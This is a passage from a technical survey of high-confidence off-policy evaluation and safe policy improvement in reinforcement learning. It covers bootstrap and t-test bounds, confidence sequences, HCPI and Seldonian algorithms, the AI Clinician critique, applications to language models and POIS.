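The t-test and the bootstrap are least trustworthy for policies that usually do well but occasionally do great harm, because rare disasters give the returns a long lower tail instead of a long upper one. Suppose the target and behaviour policies are the same, so every weight is 1, and that one run in a hundred ends with a return of 0 while the rest earn 1. The true expected return is 0.99. A log of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no disaster. In that case the sample variance is zero and every bootstrap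 resample averages 1, so both methods give a lower bound of 1, which is too high. Their error rate is therefore at least 37% instead of the intended 5%. With c = 1, the clipped bound from the same log is about 0.91, which is below the true expected return.

Many analysts accept this risk. Jiang and Li report that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that analysts use normal approximations instead. Thomas and colleagues reasonably defend the t-test by arguing that when the environment drifts, assuming a normal distribution may be the smaller error. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines the bootstrap with learned models of how the environment moves from state to state. Its methods needed far less data than importance sampling on two test problems, but a wrong model can bias the bound in either direction.

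### Checking the bound as data arrive

All the bounds so far hold for a sample size fixed in advance. If the lower bound falls just short of the baseline, and the firm collects another month of data and tries again, each new attempt is another chance to err, and the overall error rate can rise above δ. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) solves this with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. A firm can check the latest bound after every customer and switch to the new policy as soon as the bound exceeds the baseline.

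The construction works like a series of bets. To test whether the expected return could be as low as some value m, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it by 1 + λ(X − m) after each observation X. The gambler may use earlier data to set the stake λ, but must keep it below 1/m so that the money never goes negative. If the true mean is m, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the true mean is higher than m, sensible bets tend to make money. The lower bound at any time is the smallest m against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units.

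This argument requires X to be non-negative but puts no upper limit on it, so the analyst does not have to know the largest possible weight or choose a cap. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a trial that assigns a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. Most weights for treated patients are 5 and the largest is 1,000. A bound that scales with the largest weight would be far too wide, because most of the weights are much smaller.

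*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) used betting for a fixed behaviour policy. Waudby-Smith and colleagues extended it to behaviour policies that learn during data collection, provided these policies always give a positive probability to every action the target policy might take. They also derived a confidence sequence for the difference between two policies' values, which is tighter than bounding each value separately. In a simulation with a fixed sample size, their 90% intervals were considerably narrower than those from the 2015 clipped bound, though they caution that the comparison is not comprehensive. The betting bound can fail if the policy's value changes during data collection, so they offer a different sequence that covers the average value so far.

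Both papers deal with contextual bandits, which are one-step decisions such as choosing an advertisement for each visitor. The betting argument also works for longer trajectories if each whole trajectory counts as one observation, but this doesn't make X less variable. The argument also doesn't cover a target policy that keeps learning after deployment. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) points out that no standard interval method allows the target policy to depend on earlier decisions.

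### Other ways to handle the weights

The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights, so each observation's contribution depends on the others and the standard inequalities do not apply. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound for this estimator in the one-step case. The method simulates new draws of the actions from the behaviour policy and measures how much the normalised weights change. The bound subtracts a margin based on that change from the estimate, multiplies the result by a factor of at most 1 to allow for bias, and subtracts a little more to allow for random variation in which customers or patients appeared.

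This bound requires a behaviour policy that the analyst can query at will. Its proof also assumes that exactly one action in each situation earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. In a simulated test with 10,000 decisions and an effective sample size of 655, the bound stayed below the true value in all 100 repetitions and was tighter than its main competitors at low error rates. The lower end of an interval based on large-sample theory was much closer to the true value, but exceeded it too often when δ was small.

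Kuzborskij and colleagues also used their bound to choose among three policies on eight real data sets. The chosen policies had average rewards of 0.90 to 0.91, while those chosen by a doubly robust estimate with no bound had average rewards between 0.21 and 0.91, depending on the data set. Choosing by an estimate alone tends to select a policy whose few matching records happened to turn out well. Kuzborskij and colleagues leave the extension to longer trajectories for future work.

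A different approach shrinks large weights smoothly. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021), in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, introduced a family of such corrections, and one member replaces each weight w with

w / (1 − λ + λw)

A weight of 1 stays at 1, and no weight can exceed 1/λ. Unlike a hard cap, the formula is smooth, so an algorithm can follow its gradient when searching for a better policy.

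The 2025 extension, *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, shows how much the correction reduces the error that an analyst must allow for at confidence 1 − δ. With plain or self-normalised weights, this error can be as large as a constant times G_max · √(d2 / (δn)). Bounds from Chebyshev's inequality have this form, as does the closely related Cantelli bound that Metelli, Faccio and colleagues use in policy search. With a well-chosen λ, ln(1/δ) replaces 1/δ. Constants aside, that makes the error 2.6 times smaller at δ = 0.05 and 12 times smaller at δ = 0.001. The paper also proves that no estimator can improve on this rate in the worst case, so d2 cannot be removed without further assumptions.

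The constants still matter. For the 1,000 ten-step trajectories, the guaranteed error is about 8.4, more than the expected return of 8, whereas the clipped bound gives a usable value of 3.5. The best λ also depends on d2, which the analyst rarely knows. The extension includes a way to set λ from the data, but its guarantee requires a further condition on the moments of the weights.

For long trajectories, it may be better to avoid trajectory weights. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) starts from the equations that link the value of each state and action to the values that follow, and computes an interval for the target policy's value without knowing the behaviour policy. Its intervals were tighter and more accurate than those of earlier methods on several benchmarks, though the result depends on how well the chosen family of functions can represent the state-action values. *PERRY*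 instead supplements the real log with synthetic data.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

The AI Clinician was an early attempt to use such bounds on real medical decisions. It learned from intensive care records to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) used bootstrapped bounds to compare the system's policy with the doctors', and concluded that the value of the system's chosen treatments was "on average reliably higher". In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses had matched the system's recommendations. Those patients may have been less ill to begin with, however, which weakens the second finding as evidence for the policy.

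Critics doubted that records like these could support such a firm conclusion. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* reports an effective sample size of only a few dozen for one sepsis policy tested on 3,855 patients. A bootstrap can only resample those few dozen informative histories and cannot add the kinds of patients missing from them.

*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* gives a more worrying example. A policy that never treats critically ill patients could score very well, because doctors almost always treat such patients and the records of those who died would get weights near zero.

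A bootstrap lower bound can be too high when the data contain no examples of an action the new policy would take. Suppose there are 900 mildly ill patients and 100 critical ones. Doctors treat a random half of the mild cases and all of the critical ones. Every untreated mild patient survives, but every critical patient would die without treatment. A policy of never treating anyone therefore has a true survival rate of 90%. The importance weight for this policy is 2 for each of the 450 untreated patients and 0 for everyone else. With self-normalised weights, the estimated survival rate is 100%. Every bootstrap resample gives the same estimate, so the 95% lower bound is also 100%.

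If survival scores 1 and death scores 0, plain weights give the correct 90%, because the missing critical patients count as zeros. If survival scores 0 and death scores −1, plain weights give the policy a perfect score. The clipped bound requires non-negative returns, which would exclude the second scoring.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues responded to reviews of the study with a more detailed account of the work in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Some later studies report more of the information readers need to judge the bounds. In the sedation study, Lee and colleagues gave the effective sample size alongside their bootstrapped intervals. They also gave the recommended dose a probability of 0.99 and spread the remaining 0.01 over the other doses, so that one disagreement with the clinicians did not remove a patient from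 the estimate entirely. Even so, the lower end of their interval was far below the clinicians' score, so this evidence did not justify replacing the clinicians' policy.

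## Testing a candidate policy before it replaces the old one

The bounds above apply to a target policy chosen in advance. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues used them to choose the policy as well. Users of their algorithm, HCPI, set a floor, which is the lowest expected return they will accept, and δ, the accepted chance of getting a policy below that floor. HCPI then returns either a new policy or "no solution found", in which case the user keeps the old one.

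### One search and one test

HCPI has four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to search for a single candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return, with the clipped bound, Student's t-test or the bootstrap.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at or above the floor. Otherwise, report "no solution found".

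Thomas and colleagues explain the split with an example of a search over two policies. Suppose the algorithm tested both on the whole log and returned one that passed. Each test has up to a δ chance of passing a policy below the floor, so the algorithm's error rate can be as high as 2δ. This is the multiple comparisons problem, and it gets worse as the search widens. With twenty bad policies, δ = 0.05 and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. HCPI can search any number of policies because it evaluates only one of them on the test set.

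Splitting the log leaves less data for the test. In the ten-step running example, the clipped bound needs about 3,000 trajectories to show that the target policy beats the behaviour policy, so the whole log has to contain about 3,750.

Any learning algorithm could propose the candidate, but the best policy may have little chance of passing the test. In the running example, the best policy always picks A and earns 10, but only one in 1,024 trajectories from the behaviour policy consists entirely of A's. A test set of 800 trajectories has a 46% chance of containing none, in which case the estimated return is zero.

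HCPI's search therefore predicts the result of the test. For each policy, it uses the training set to predict what the lower bound would be with as many trajectories as the test set contains. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose predicted bound reaches the floor. If none reaches the floor, it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound.

With a small training set, the search often overfits by picking a policy that looks excellent because of a few lucky trajectories and then fails the test. The user misses a possible improvement, but the algorithm is no less safe. To reduce overfitting, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures, which follow a new policy with probability α at each step and the initial policy otherwise. With α = 0.5, an action that the initial policy takes 40% of the time can have a probability between 20% and 70% under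 the mixture. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation, searching on most of the training set, checking the result on the part left out, and repeating this for up to 20 different parts.

A mixture is also easier to test. In the running example, an equal mixture of the behaviour and target policies picks A 65% of the time. Its expected return over ten steps is 6.5, compared with 8 for the target policy, but d2 falls from 21.6 to 2.4. With a log of 200 trajectories, 160 of them in the test set, the t-test typically gives a bound of about 5.2 for the mixture and 2.3 for the target policy, so only the mixture would pass with a floor of 5.

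### What the guarantee assumes

Like any estimate from old data, the test is reliable only if the environment stays the same after the switch. A general fall in demand may do little harm, since it would lower the old policy's return too. But drug resistance could make a candidate that relies on the drug worse than the policy it replaced.

The logged probabilities for the behaviour policy also have to be right. In the ten-step example, suppose the behaviour policy picks A 55% of the time, but the log gives the probability as 50%. A new policy that picks A 53% of the time is slightly worse, with an expected return of 5.3 against 5.5. But its estimated return averages about 6.2, so with a large enough log it would pass the test almost every time. Actions that the behaviour policy never takes are less dangerous here, because HCPI rescales returns so that none are negative.

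The bounds assume that the trajectories are independent. If a database error made every trajectory appear four times, the t-test would subtract about half as much from the estimate as it should. Repeated visits by the same patient can cause a milder version of this problem.

False records can do even more damage. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) studied attackers who add invented trajectories to the test data. ("Seldonian" refers to a wider class of algorithms that includes HCPI.) The most damaging addition is a trajectory with the largest possible weight and return, and they found that a single corrupted record can cause several algorithms to badly violate their guarantees. In the running example, one invented trajectory of ten A's raises the average of 1,000 reweighted returns by about 1.1. If the analyst caps reweighted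 returns at 55, it raises the average by at most about 0.06. Accidental errors, such as a misread doctor's note, could have a similar effect. Ozisik and Thomas propose a more robust algorithm, but the user has to know an upper limit on the number of corrupted records.

The candidate must not depend on the test set. HCPI ensures this within a single run, but not across runs. If an analyst gets "no solution found", changes the search settings and tries again on the same test set, they have tested two policies, and the error rate can reach 2δ.

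The last assumption is that the floor is no lower than the old policy's true return. The guarantee is only that the new policy's return is unlikely to fall below the floor the user entered. Thomas and colleagues used an estimate of the initial policy's return, which may be too low. The error is usually small because estimating the return of a policy already in use requires no reweighting. With 1,000 trajectories in the running example, the standard error of the floor is 0.05, compared with about 1.4 for the target policy's estimated return. A careful user can still set the floor to an upper confidence bound on the old policy's return, as Ozisik and Thomas mention. If that bound and the lower bound on the new policy's return are each allowed an error rate of δ/2, the total error rate is at most δ.

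### Repeating the test as data arrive

A firm that has switched to a better policy will probably want to improve it again. Thomas and colleagues' Daedalus algorithm does this in rounds. It keeps a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only the initial one. In each round, it selects the policy on the list with the highest estimated return and uses it to generate a fixed number of trajectories. It adds a fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set, then runs HCPI. If a candidate passes and has a higher estimated return than every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it to the list and empties the test set.

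The user may raise the floor as the policies improve, but in the experiments it stayed at the initial policy's estimated return. With the floor fixed there, the guarantee protects against doing worse than the initial policy, but a later policy could still be worse than the one it replaces.

Emptying the test set discards a lot of useful data, so a variant called Daedalus2 keeps that data. This makes the candidates depend on the data used to test them. Old test results influence which policy runs next, that policy's trajectories influence the next candidate, and the algorithm then tests that candidate partly on the old test data. Thomas and colleagues compare this to using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. They expect the resulting bias to be small compared with the benefit of a growing test set. This is plausible, but with the clipped bound, Daedalus2's strict guarantee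 holds only until the policy first changes.

The 2015 paper also understated the risk of repeated testing. It gave 2δ as the upper limit on the probability of accepting at least one policy below the floor over k rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ after Dohyun P. Kim pointed out the mistake. At δ = 0.05, the limit for ten rounds is therefore 50% instead of 10%, and from twenty rounds onwards there is no guarantee. The limit is the sum of the rounds' error rates, so the true risk may be lower. If the rounds were independent, the limit for ten would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But the rounds share training data, and the erratum leaves open whether the 40% limit holds.

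A user who plans ten rounds can restore the overall guarantee by testing each candidate at δ/10. This loosens the clipped bound only modestly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of 1/δ. The variance part of its penalty grows by 27%. A confidence sequence would not solve the problem by itself, because it covers repeated tests of one policy, and Daedalus may propose a different candidate in every round.

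### Results on three test problems

Thomas and colleagues tried their algorithms on a small grid, the mountain-car problem and an advertising problem built from a large company's data. They set δ to 0.05 and the floor to the estimated return of the initial policy.

On mountain car, HCPI with the clipped bound found an improvement from a log of 900 trajectories. Cross-validation reduced this to 400. With 50 trajectories and no cross-validation, HCPI with this bound never changed the policy. The t-test needed less data than the clipped bound, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three methods moved directly to an optimal policy.

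With 200 trajectories and either the t-test or the bootstrap, Daedalus2 reached an average return between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a single run of HCPI reached about 0.6. Each policy that Daedalus2 accepts collects trajectories more like those of even better policies, which keeps the importance weights from growing too large. With the bootstrap, 50 trajectories were enough to support an improvement at the 95% level. This result needs some caution because Thomas found, in a simulation with a million trials, that the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above the intended 5%.

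In the grid problem, an agent loses a point for every step and has at most ten steps to reach the opposite corner. The initial policy was decent but could be improved. The bounds ranked in the same order as on mountain car.

In the advertising runs, data from up to 3,000 visitors was enough to justify a policy change, even with the clipped bound. The same bound needed 2 million trajectories in the earlier advertising test, which used another company's data and a target policy that was fixed in advance and only about 12% better than the old one. HCPI can look for a policy whose improvement is easier to prove, which probably explains part of the difference.

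Daedalus2 never accepted a policy below the floor in the grid and advertising problems, and it did so less than 0.6% of the time on mountain car. These rates are far below the allowed 5%, but the test could have been harder. An algorithm can wrongly accept a candidate only if it is below the floor, and these initial policies were easy to improve on. Starting from a policy already close to the best would have given the algorithms more chances to make a mistake.

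The main drawbacks Thomas and colleagues report are heavy computation and a need for more data than ordinary learning algorithms require. They also tried conservative policy iteration, an older method that guarantees improvement in theory. On the grid, it would have needed more trajectories than they plotted before changing the policy even once.

### Harms other than a lower return

HCPI counts only a fall in the expected return as harm. That suits an advertiser who cares about clicks, but a medical policy could improve the average outcome while making a dangerous side effect more common. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, therefore let the user define what to avoid. The user supplies a measure g, which is positive when a policy's behaviour is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

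Pr(g(policy returned) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, let the user set several constraints at once, each with its own δ. They still choose a candidate on one part of the data and test it on the other, and they return "no solution found" if the candidate fails. HCPI is the special case in which the only undesirable behaviour is a fall in the main objective.

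The main reinforcement learning example in "Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines" uses a detailed simulator of a person with type 1 diabetes. The policy decides how much insulin the person injects before a meal, and the constraint is that low blood sugar must not become more common. A comparison method used importance sampling to pick the policy with the highest estimated return, with a penalty for low blood sugar in the reward. It often chose policies that made low blood sugar more common, since a penalty only discourages the harm and a noisy estimate can still make a harmful policy look good. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such a policy in 200 trials, and it found improvements from one to five months of data.

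The framework also applies to predictions. Thomas and colleagues used the records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The new algorithms kept the difference in average error between the two groups within 0.05, with a probability of about 95%.

For these algorithms, δ is only an approximate limit because they assume that averages are normally distributed. An algorithm that relies on a reasonable but false assumption is called "quasi-Seldonian". *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of this work, argues that strict algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical. The approximate versions can therefore be a sensible compromise, provided the user knows that δ is not a strict limit.

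No version protects against a harm that the user did not think to define. A review of Ozisik and Thomas's paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2020) suggested warning casual readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace requirements such as medical oversight of diabetes treatment.

### Testing the difference from the baseline

A test can put a lower bound on the difference between the two policies' expected returns instead of comparing the new policy with a fixed floor. When the baseline produced the log, each trajectory contributes (w(τ) − 1) · G(τ) to the estimated difference. If the policies are similar, most weights are close to 1 and most of the noise cancels. For example, suppose a new policy in the ten-step example picks A 55% of the time, which raises the expected return from 5 to 5.5. The variance per trajectory is about 4.1 for the difference and 12.0 for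 the new policy's return alone. With a normal approximation, a test of the difference typically takes about 45 trajectories to show the improvement. A test of the new policy's return alone takes about 130, even if the user knows the baseline's return exactly.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of test for one-step choices between two treatments. Its algorithm first finds a group of policies that all look nearly optimal. When these policies disagree about a patient, the algorithm can abstain and leave the decision to the baseline policy. The new policy and the baseline then choose the same treatment, so these patients add neither to the estimated difference between the two policies nor to its noise.

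A setting called the abstention bonus controls how often the algorithm abstains. Sawarni and colleagues try five values of it and test the resulting policies in order on the same held-out data until one passes. To allow for five tests, they run each one at δ/5, a method called the Bonferroni correction. At δ = 0.05, this makes the margin subtracted from the estimate about 41% wider than for a single test. HCPI avoids the wider margin by testing only one candidate, but it has no other to try if that candidate fails.

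In simulations with at least 1,000 patients, the method improved on the baseline more often, and by more on average, than two versions of HCPI, one with a finite-sample bound and one with a t-test. Its rate of harmful changes stayed at or below 5%. The t-test version is the fairer comparison, since Sawarni and colleagues' test also relies on a normal approximation. With 500 patients or fewer, the best results came from a simpler method that picks the policy with the highest estimated value, without abstaining, and tests it against the baseline. The results do not show how the method would do on long trajectories, where the weights cause most of the difficulty.

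An algorithm can also move part of the way towards the new policy instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy and an optimised one whose safety is unknown. It limits the ratio of each action's probability under the deployed policy to its probability under the safe policy. Raising the limit moves the deployed policy from the safe one towards the optimised one. The algorithm uses data from the safe policy to estimate the risk at each limit it checks. It then chooses the highest limit for which the estimated risk plus a margin is acceptable at that limit and at every lower one checked.

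Prinster and colleagues also account for the bias from choosing among many policies, but they keep the expected loss at or below a chosen level, whereas HCPI limits the probability of returning a bad policy. A user who will deploy only once may prefer HCPI's guarantee, because a low expected loss still allows an occasional bad choice. In one of their experiments, on designing biological molecules, moderate risk control improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work.

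### Language models

A language model is also a policy, with the user's prompt as the state and the response as the action. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the Seldonian test to language models trained on people's judgements of their responses. They first use those judgements to train two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. They then train the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. During this training they add a large margin to the measured harm, so that the finished model is likely to pass the Seldonian test.

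The test uses prompts held back from training. The new model answers them, the scoring model rates the harm in each answer, and a t-test gives an upper confidence bound on the average harm. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "no solution found". HCPI uses importance weights because some policies, such as a hospital's dosing policy, can't be tried out without affecting people. This test doesn't need them, because the new model can answer the test prompts without any user seeing the answers.

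However, the guarantee now depends on the model that scores the harm. If that model scores harmful answers as harmless, a larger test set will not correct the error. The limit also applies to average harm, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. Chittepu and colleagues assume that prompts stay the same after deployment, but warn that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

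In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 9.5%, which only just supports the claim that the rate is at most δ. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials provide little evidence of how well it rejects unsafe models. Chittepu and colleagues also compared the new method with an earlier one that had no safety test, running the comparison only once for each of five harm limits. The new method met all five limits, while the earlier one missed the two strictest.

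In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) need importance weights to choose N for best-of-N sampling. In this method, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a scoring model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N gives higher scores, but the scoring model is imperfect, so the chosen responses may get worse beyond some point. To choose N, they use a log that contains one ordinary response to each prompt and a measure of its actual quality.

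The weights here are unusually simple. If a share q of the model's possible responses to a prompt score lower than the logged one, and ties are negligible, the logged response has the weight

w = N · q^(N−1)

This formula does not require the probability of the response, which companies that sell access to models often do not reveal. The user only has to generate more responses and count how many score lower. The weight never exceeds N, however long the response is. Its second moment is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, which grows roughly in proportion to N rather than exponentially with the number of words.

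Even so, large values of N leave little usable data. At N = 256, a response that scores higher than 99% of the others has a weight of about 20, but one that scores higher than 90% has a weight of almost zero. For 3,973 prompts, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 31, and Schweisthal and colleagues measured about 25.

The "no-harm" rule for choosing N computes a lower bound on the improvement over N = 1 for every value of N considered. It widens the margins so that all the bounds hold at once with the chosen probability, then picks the N with the highest lower bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. Because the bounds already allow for the search over N, the rule does not need a separate test set. The guarantee is only approximate for a finite log, but it becomes exact as the log grows.

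Schweisthal and colleagues also tested a harder case, missing from the HCPI experiments, in which the baseline is already the best choice. Qwen3.5-4B answered school mathematics problems, and with one of the scoring models any N above 1 made its answers less accurate. Choosing the N with the highest estimated value did harm in 77% of trials with plain importance weights and in 73% with a doubly robust estimator. The no-harm rule reduced these figures to 1% and 14%. The 14% would be too high for a guarantee at the usual 5% level. Schweisthal and colleagues link it to the doubly robust estimator's confidence intervals, which are too narrow at large N, where few prompts have any weight.

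With a better scoring model and plain weights, choosing the N with the highest estimate raised the same language model's accuracy by 2.57 percentage points, but the no-harm rule raised it by only 0.38 points. With the doubly robust estimator, the gains were 2.91 and 2.23 points. The doubly robust estimator therefore kept more of the improvement under the no-harm rule, although plain weights were safer in the difficult case.

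## Maximising a lower bound: policy optimisation via importance sampling (POIS)

HCPI searches for a new policy on one part of the log and tests it on the rest. POIS, which Metelli et al. introduced in 2018, has no such test. It moves to the policy with the highest lower confidence bound it can find, runs that policy to collect more data, and repeats. Metelli et al. built it for simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, where trying out a bad policy wastes only computer time.

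### Why the highest estimate is a poor guide

Picking the policy with the highest reweighted return would be simpler, but it can go wrong, as a variation on the ten-step running example shows. In this variation, a fair coin decides each reward regardless of the action, so every policy has an expected return of 5. Policies can also depend on the step number, so a policy can prescribe a fixed sequence of ten actions. The behaviour policy produces each of the 1,024 possible sequences with equal probability.

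For one of these policies, a trajectory has a weight of 1,024 if it matches the prescribed sequence and 0 if it doesn't. In a log of 1,000 trajectories, most sequences occur once or not at all, but a few usually occur five times or more. If five matching trajectories have an average return of 5, the policy's estimated return is 1,024 × 25 / 1,000, or 25.6. The highest estimate is usually above 25, although no return can exceed 10. Self-normalised weights would keep the estimates at or below 10, but the search would then choose a sequence whose trajectory happened to earn nine or ten rewards.

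Metelli and colleagues describe the general problem that a search with enough freedom leads to policies that put as much probability as possible on the best outcome in the log. These policies are far from the behaviour policy, so their estimates are the least reliable.

### The Cantelli bound

POIS subtracts a margin that grows with the distance between the two policies. The margin comes from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount. Let X be the importance-sampling estimate, J its mean and s² its variance. For any positive margin m and any positive number u,

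Pr(X − J ≥ m) ≤ (mean of (X − J + u)²) / (m + u)² = (s² + u²) / (m + u)²

The inequality holds because (X − J + u)² is at least (m + u)² whenever X exceeds J by m or more, and the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level is at most its mean divided by that level. The right-hand side is smallest at u = s²/m, where it equals s²/(s² + m²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for the margin gives m = s · √((1 − δ)/δ).

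The variance of the estimate is at most G_max² · d2 / n, where G_max is the largest possible return. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

J(π) ≥ estimate − G_max · √((1 − δ) · d2 / (δ · n))

If the running example is scored by the share of steps on which the policy picks A, the largest possible score is 1, and the target policy raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8 at any horizon. Assuming that the estimate equals its mean, the margin has to fall to 0.3 to confirm this improvement. At δ = 0.05, this takes n = 19 · d2 / 0.09 trajectories, or about 980 for 5 steps, 4,600 for 10 and 99,000 for 20.

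At ten steps, the clipped bound needs only about 3,000. Metelli and colleagues still preferred Cantelli's inequality, because it requires only that d2 be finite. For many pairs of Gaussian policies, the weights are unbounded, which rules out Hoeffding's inequality, and their tails can be too heavy for Bernstein's. Student's t-test needs a variance estimate, which relies on the same unreliable weights. The Cantelli bound also changes smoothly with the policy, so an algorithm can follow its gradient.

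### Climbing the bound

For a fixed δ, POIS maximises

estimate − λ · √(d2 / n), where λ = G_max · √((1 − δ)/δ)

The algorithm alternates between collecting data and searching:

1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of trajectories.
2. Keep that batch fixed and change the policy's parameters by gradient ascent on the penalised estimate, recomputing the weights after every change.
3. Stop when the objective no longer improves or the search reaches its limit on the number of changes.
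4. Make the resulting policy the current one and return to the first step.

In the main experiments, each batch contained 100 trajectories of up to 500 steps, and the search could make at most 10 changes to the policy per batch. Older policy-gradient methods make one change and discard the batch. POIS chooses the size of each change with a line search, which fits a parabola to the objective along the gradient and moves to the parabola's peak.

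In the ten-step running example, with 1,000 trajectories per batch, δ = 0.05 and every estimate assumed equal to its mean, the first search ends at a policy that picks A about 64% of the time. This share rises to 76%, 87%, 94% and 98% over the next four batches. Collecting new data from each policy keeps the weights moderate, as in Daedalus.

But the lower bound for the 64% policy is only 0.44, which is below the current policy's score of 0.5. HCPI with a floor of 0.5 would have returned "no solution found". POIS moves because it compares lower bounds, and the same formula gives the current policy a lower bound of just 0.36. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from one batch to the next, but some movement is almost inevitable. The second moment d2 is at its minimum when the two policies agree, so the penalty is flat there and the first change is an ordinary policy-gradient step. The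 search will take that step even if the estimated gradient is entirely noise.

### Randomness in the actions or in the parameters

POIS has two forms. In the action-based form, the policy itself is random, usually a Gaussian distribution over actions whose mean depends on the state. The importance weight is the product of one ratio per step, and d2 grows with the horizon. The exact value of d2 also depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the algorithm has to estimate it.

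The average squared weight is an unreliable estimate of d2, since a batch usually misses the trajectories with the largest weights. Metelli and colleagues instead calculate the exact second moment of the action ratio in each state on a logged trajectory, multiply these values together, and average the products over the batch. This estimate varies less between batches but is biased. Suppose action A leads to a state where the two policies differ again, and B leads to one where they agree. With the running example's probabilities, the true d2 over two steps is 1.82 but the estimate averages 1.60, so the penalty is too small. If B leads to the state where the policies differ and A to the one where they agree, the penalty is too large.

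The parameter-based form moves the randomness to the start of the trajectory. It keeps a distribution over the parameters of a policy, called a hyperpolicy, and draws one set of parameters at the start of each trajectory. A deterministic policy with those parameters then chooses every action. Two hyperpolicies that draw the same parameters produce the same distribution of trajectories from then on, so everything after the draw cancels:

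w = (probability of the parameters under the new hyperpolicy) / (probability under the old one)

For Gaussian hyperpolicies, d2 has an exact formula that depends on the number of parameters but not on the horizon. If every parameter's mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, d2 is about 2.7 for 100 parameters and 22,000 for 1,000. The parameter-based form therefore suits long tasks with simple policies, while the action-based form suits short tasks with large neural networks. The parameter-based form also can't use a hospital's old records, because the doctors' decisions didn't come from policies whose parameters were drawn from a known distribution.

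The exact formula allows a refinement called the natural gradient. For small changes, d2 − 1 is approximately a squared distance between the old and new distributions, measured by a matrix called the Fisher information. The natural gradient increases the objective fastest for a given distance, so each step has a predictable effect on the variance of the weights. The matrix is known and diagonal in the parameter-based form with independent Gaussian parameters, but must be estimated from reweighted data in the action-based form. The experiments with the action-based form used the ordinary gradient.

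For neural networks, Metelli and colleagues had to modify the parameter-based form considerably. They divided the parameters into one block per neuron and gave each block its own weights and penalty. They also replaced n/d2 with the effective sample size estimated from the observed weights. In a short test on the cart-pole task, the algorithm succeeded only with both changes. Neither change fits the proof, because each block's weights ignore simultaneous changes in the other blocks, and the estimated effective sample size never falls below 1, which caps the penalty at λ however far the hyperpolicy moves.

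### How much confidence the bound provides

Like the earlier bounds, the Cantelli bound holds only for a policy fixed in advance, but POIS applies it to whichever policy looks best on the data.

Even a one-step trajectory can show the effect. Suppose the behaviour policy picks A half the time and B otherwise, with a return of 1 for A and 0 for B. After an A, the algorithm switches to a policy that picks A 80% of the time. After a B, it switches to one that picks A 20% of the time. The reweighted return is 1.6 after an A and 0 after a B, but the new policy's true expected return is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The estimates therefore average 0.8, while the true returns average 0.5. Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence*, call this "target bias". It arises because the new policy depends on the trajectory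 used to evaluate it.

A large penalty can compensate for some of this. In the coin-toss example, each fixed sequence has a d2 of 1,024, so the penalty at δ = 0.05 is about 44 and the search rejects the lucky sequences. At δ = 0.4 the penalty is only about 12.4, and the search usually selects a policy with a "lower bound" above 12, although its expected return is 5 and no return can exceed 10.

Metelli and colleagues did use values of δ like 0.4. They tuned δ for each task to get the best returns. These are the resulting confidence levels for policies whose mean action is a linear function of the state.

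| Task | Action-based POIS | Parameter-based POIS |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 60% | 60% |
| Inverted double pendulum | 90% | 90% |
| Acrobot | 30% | 80% |
| Mountain car | 10% | 0% |
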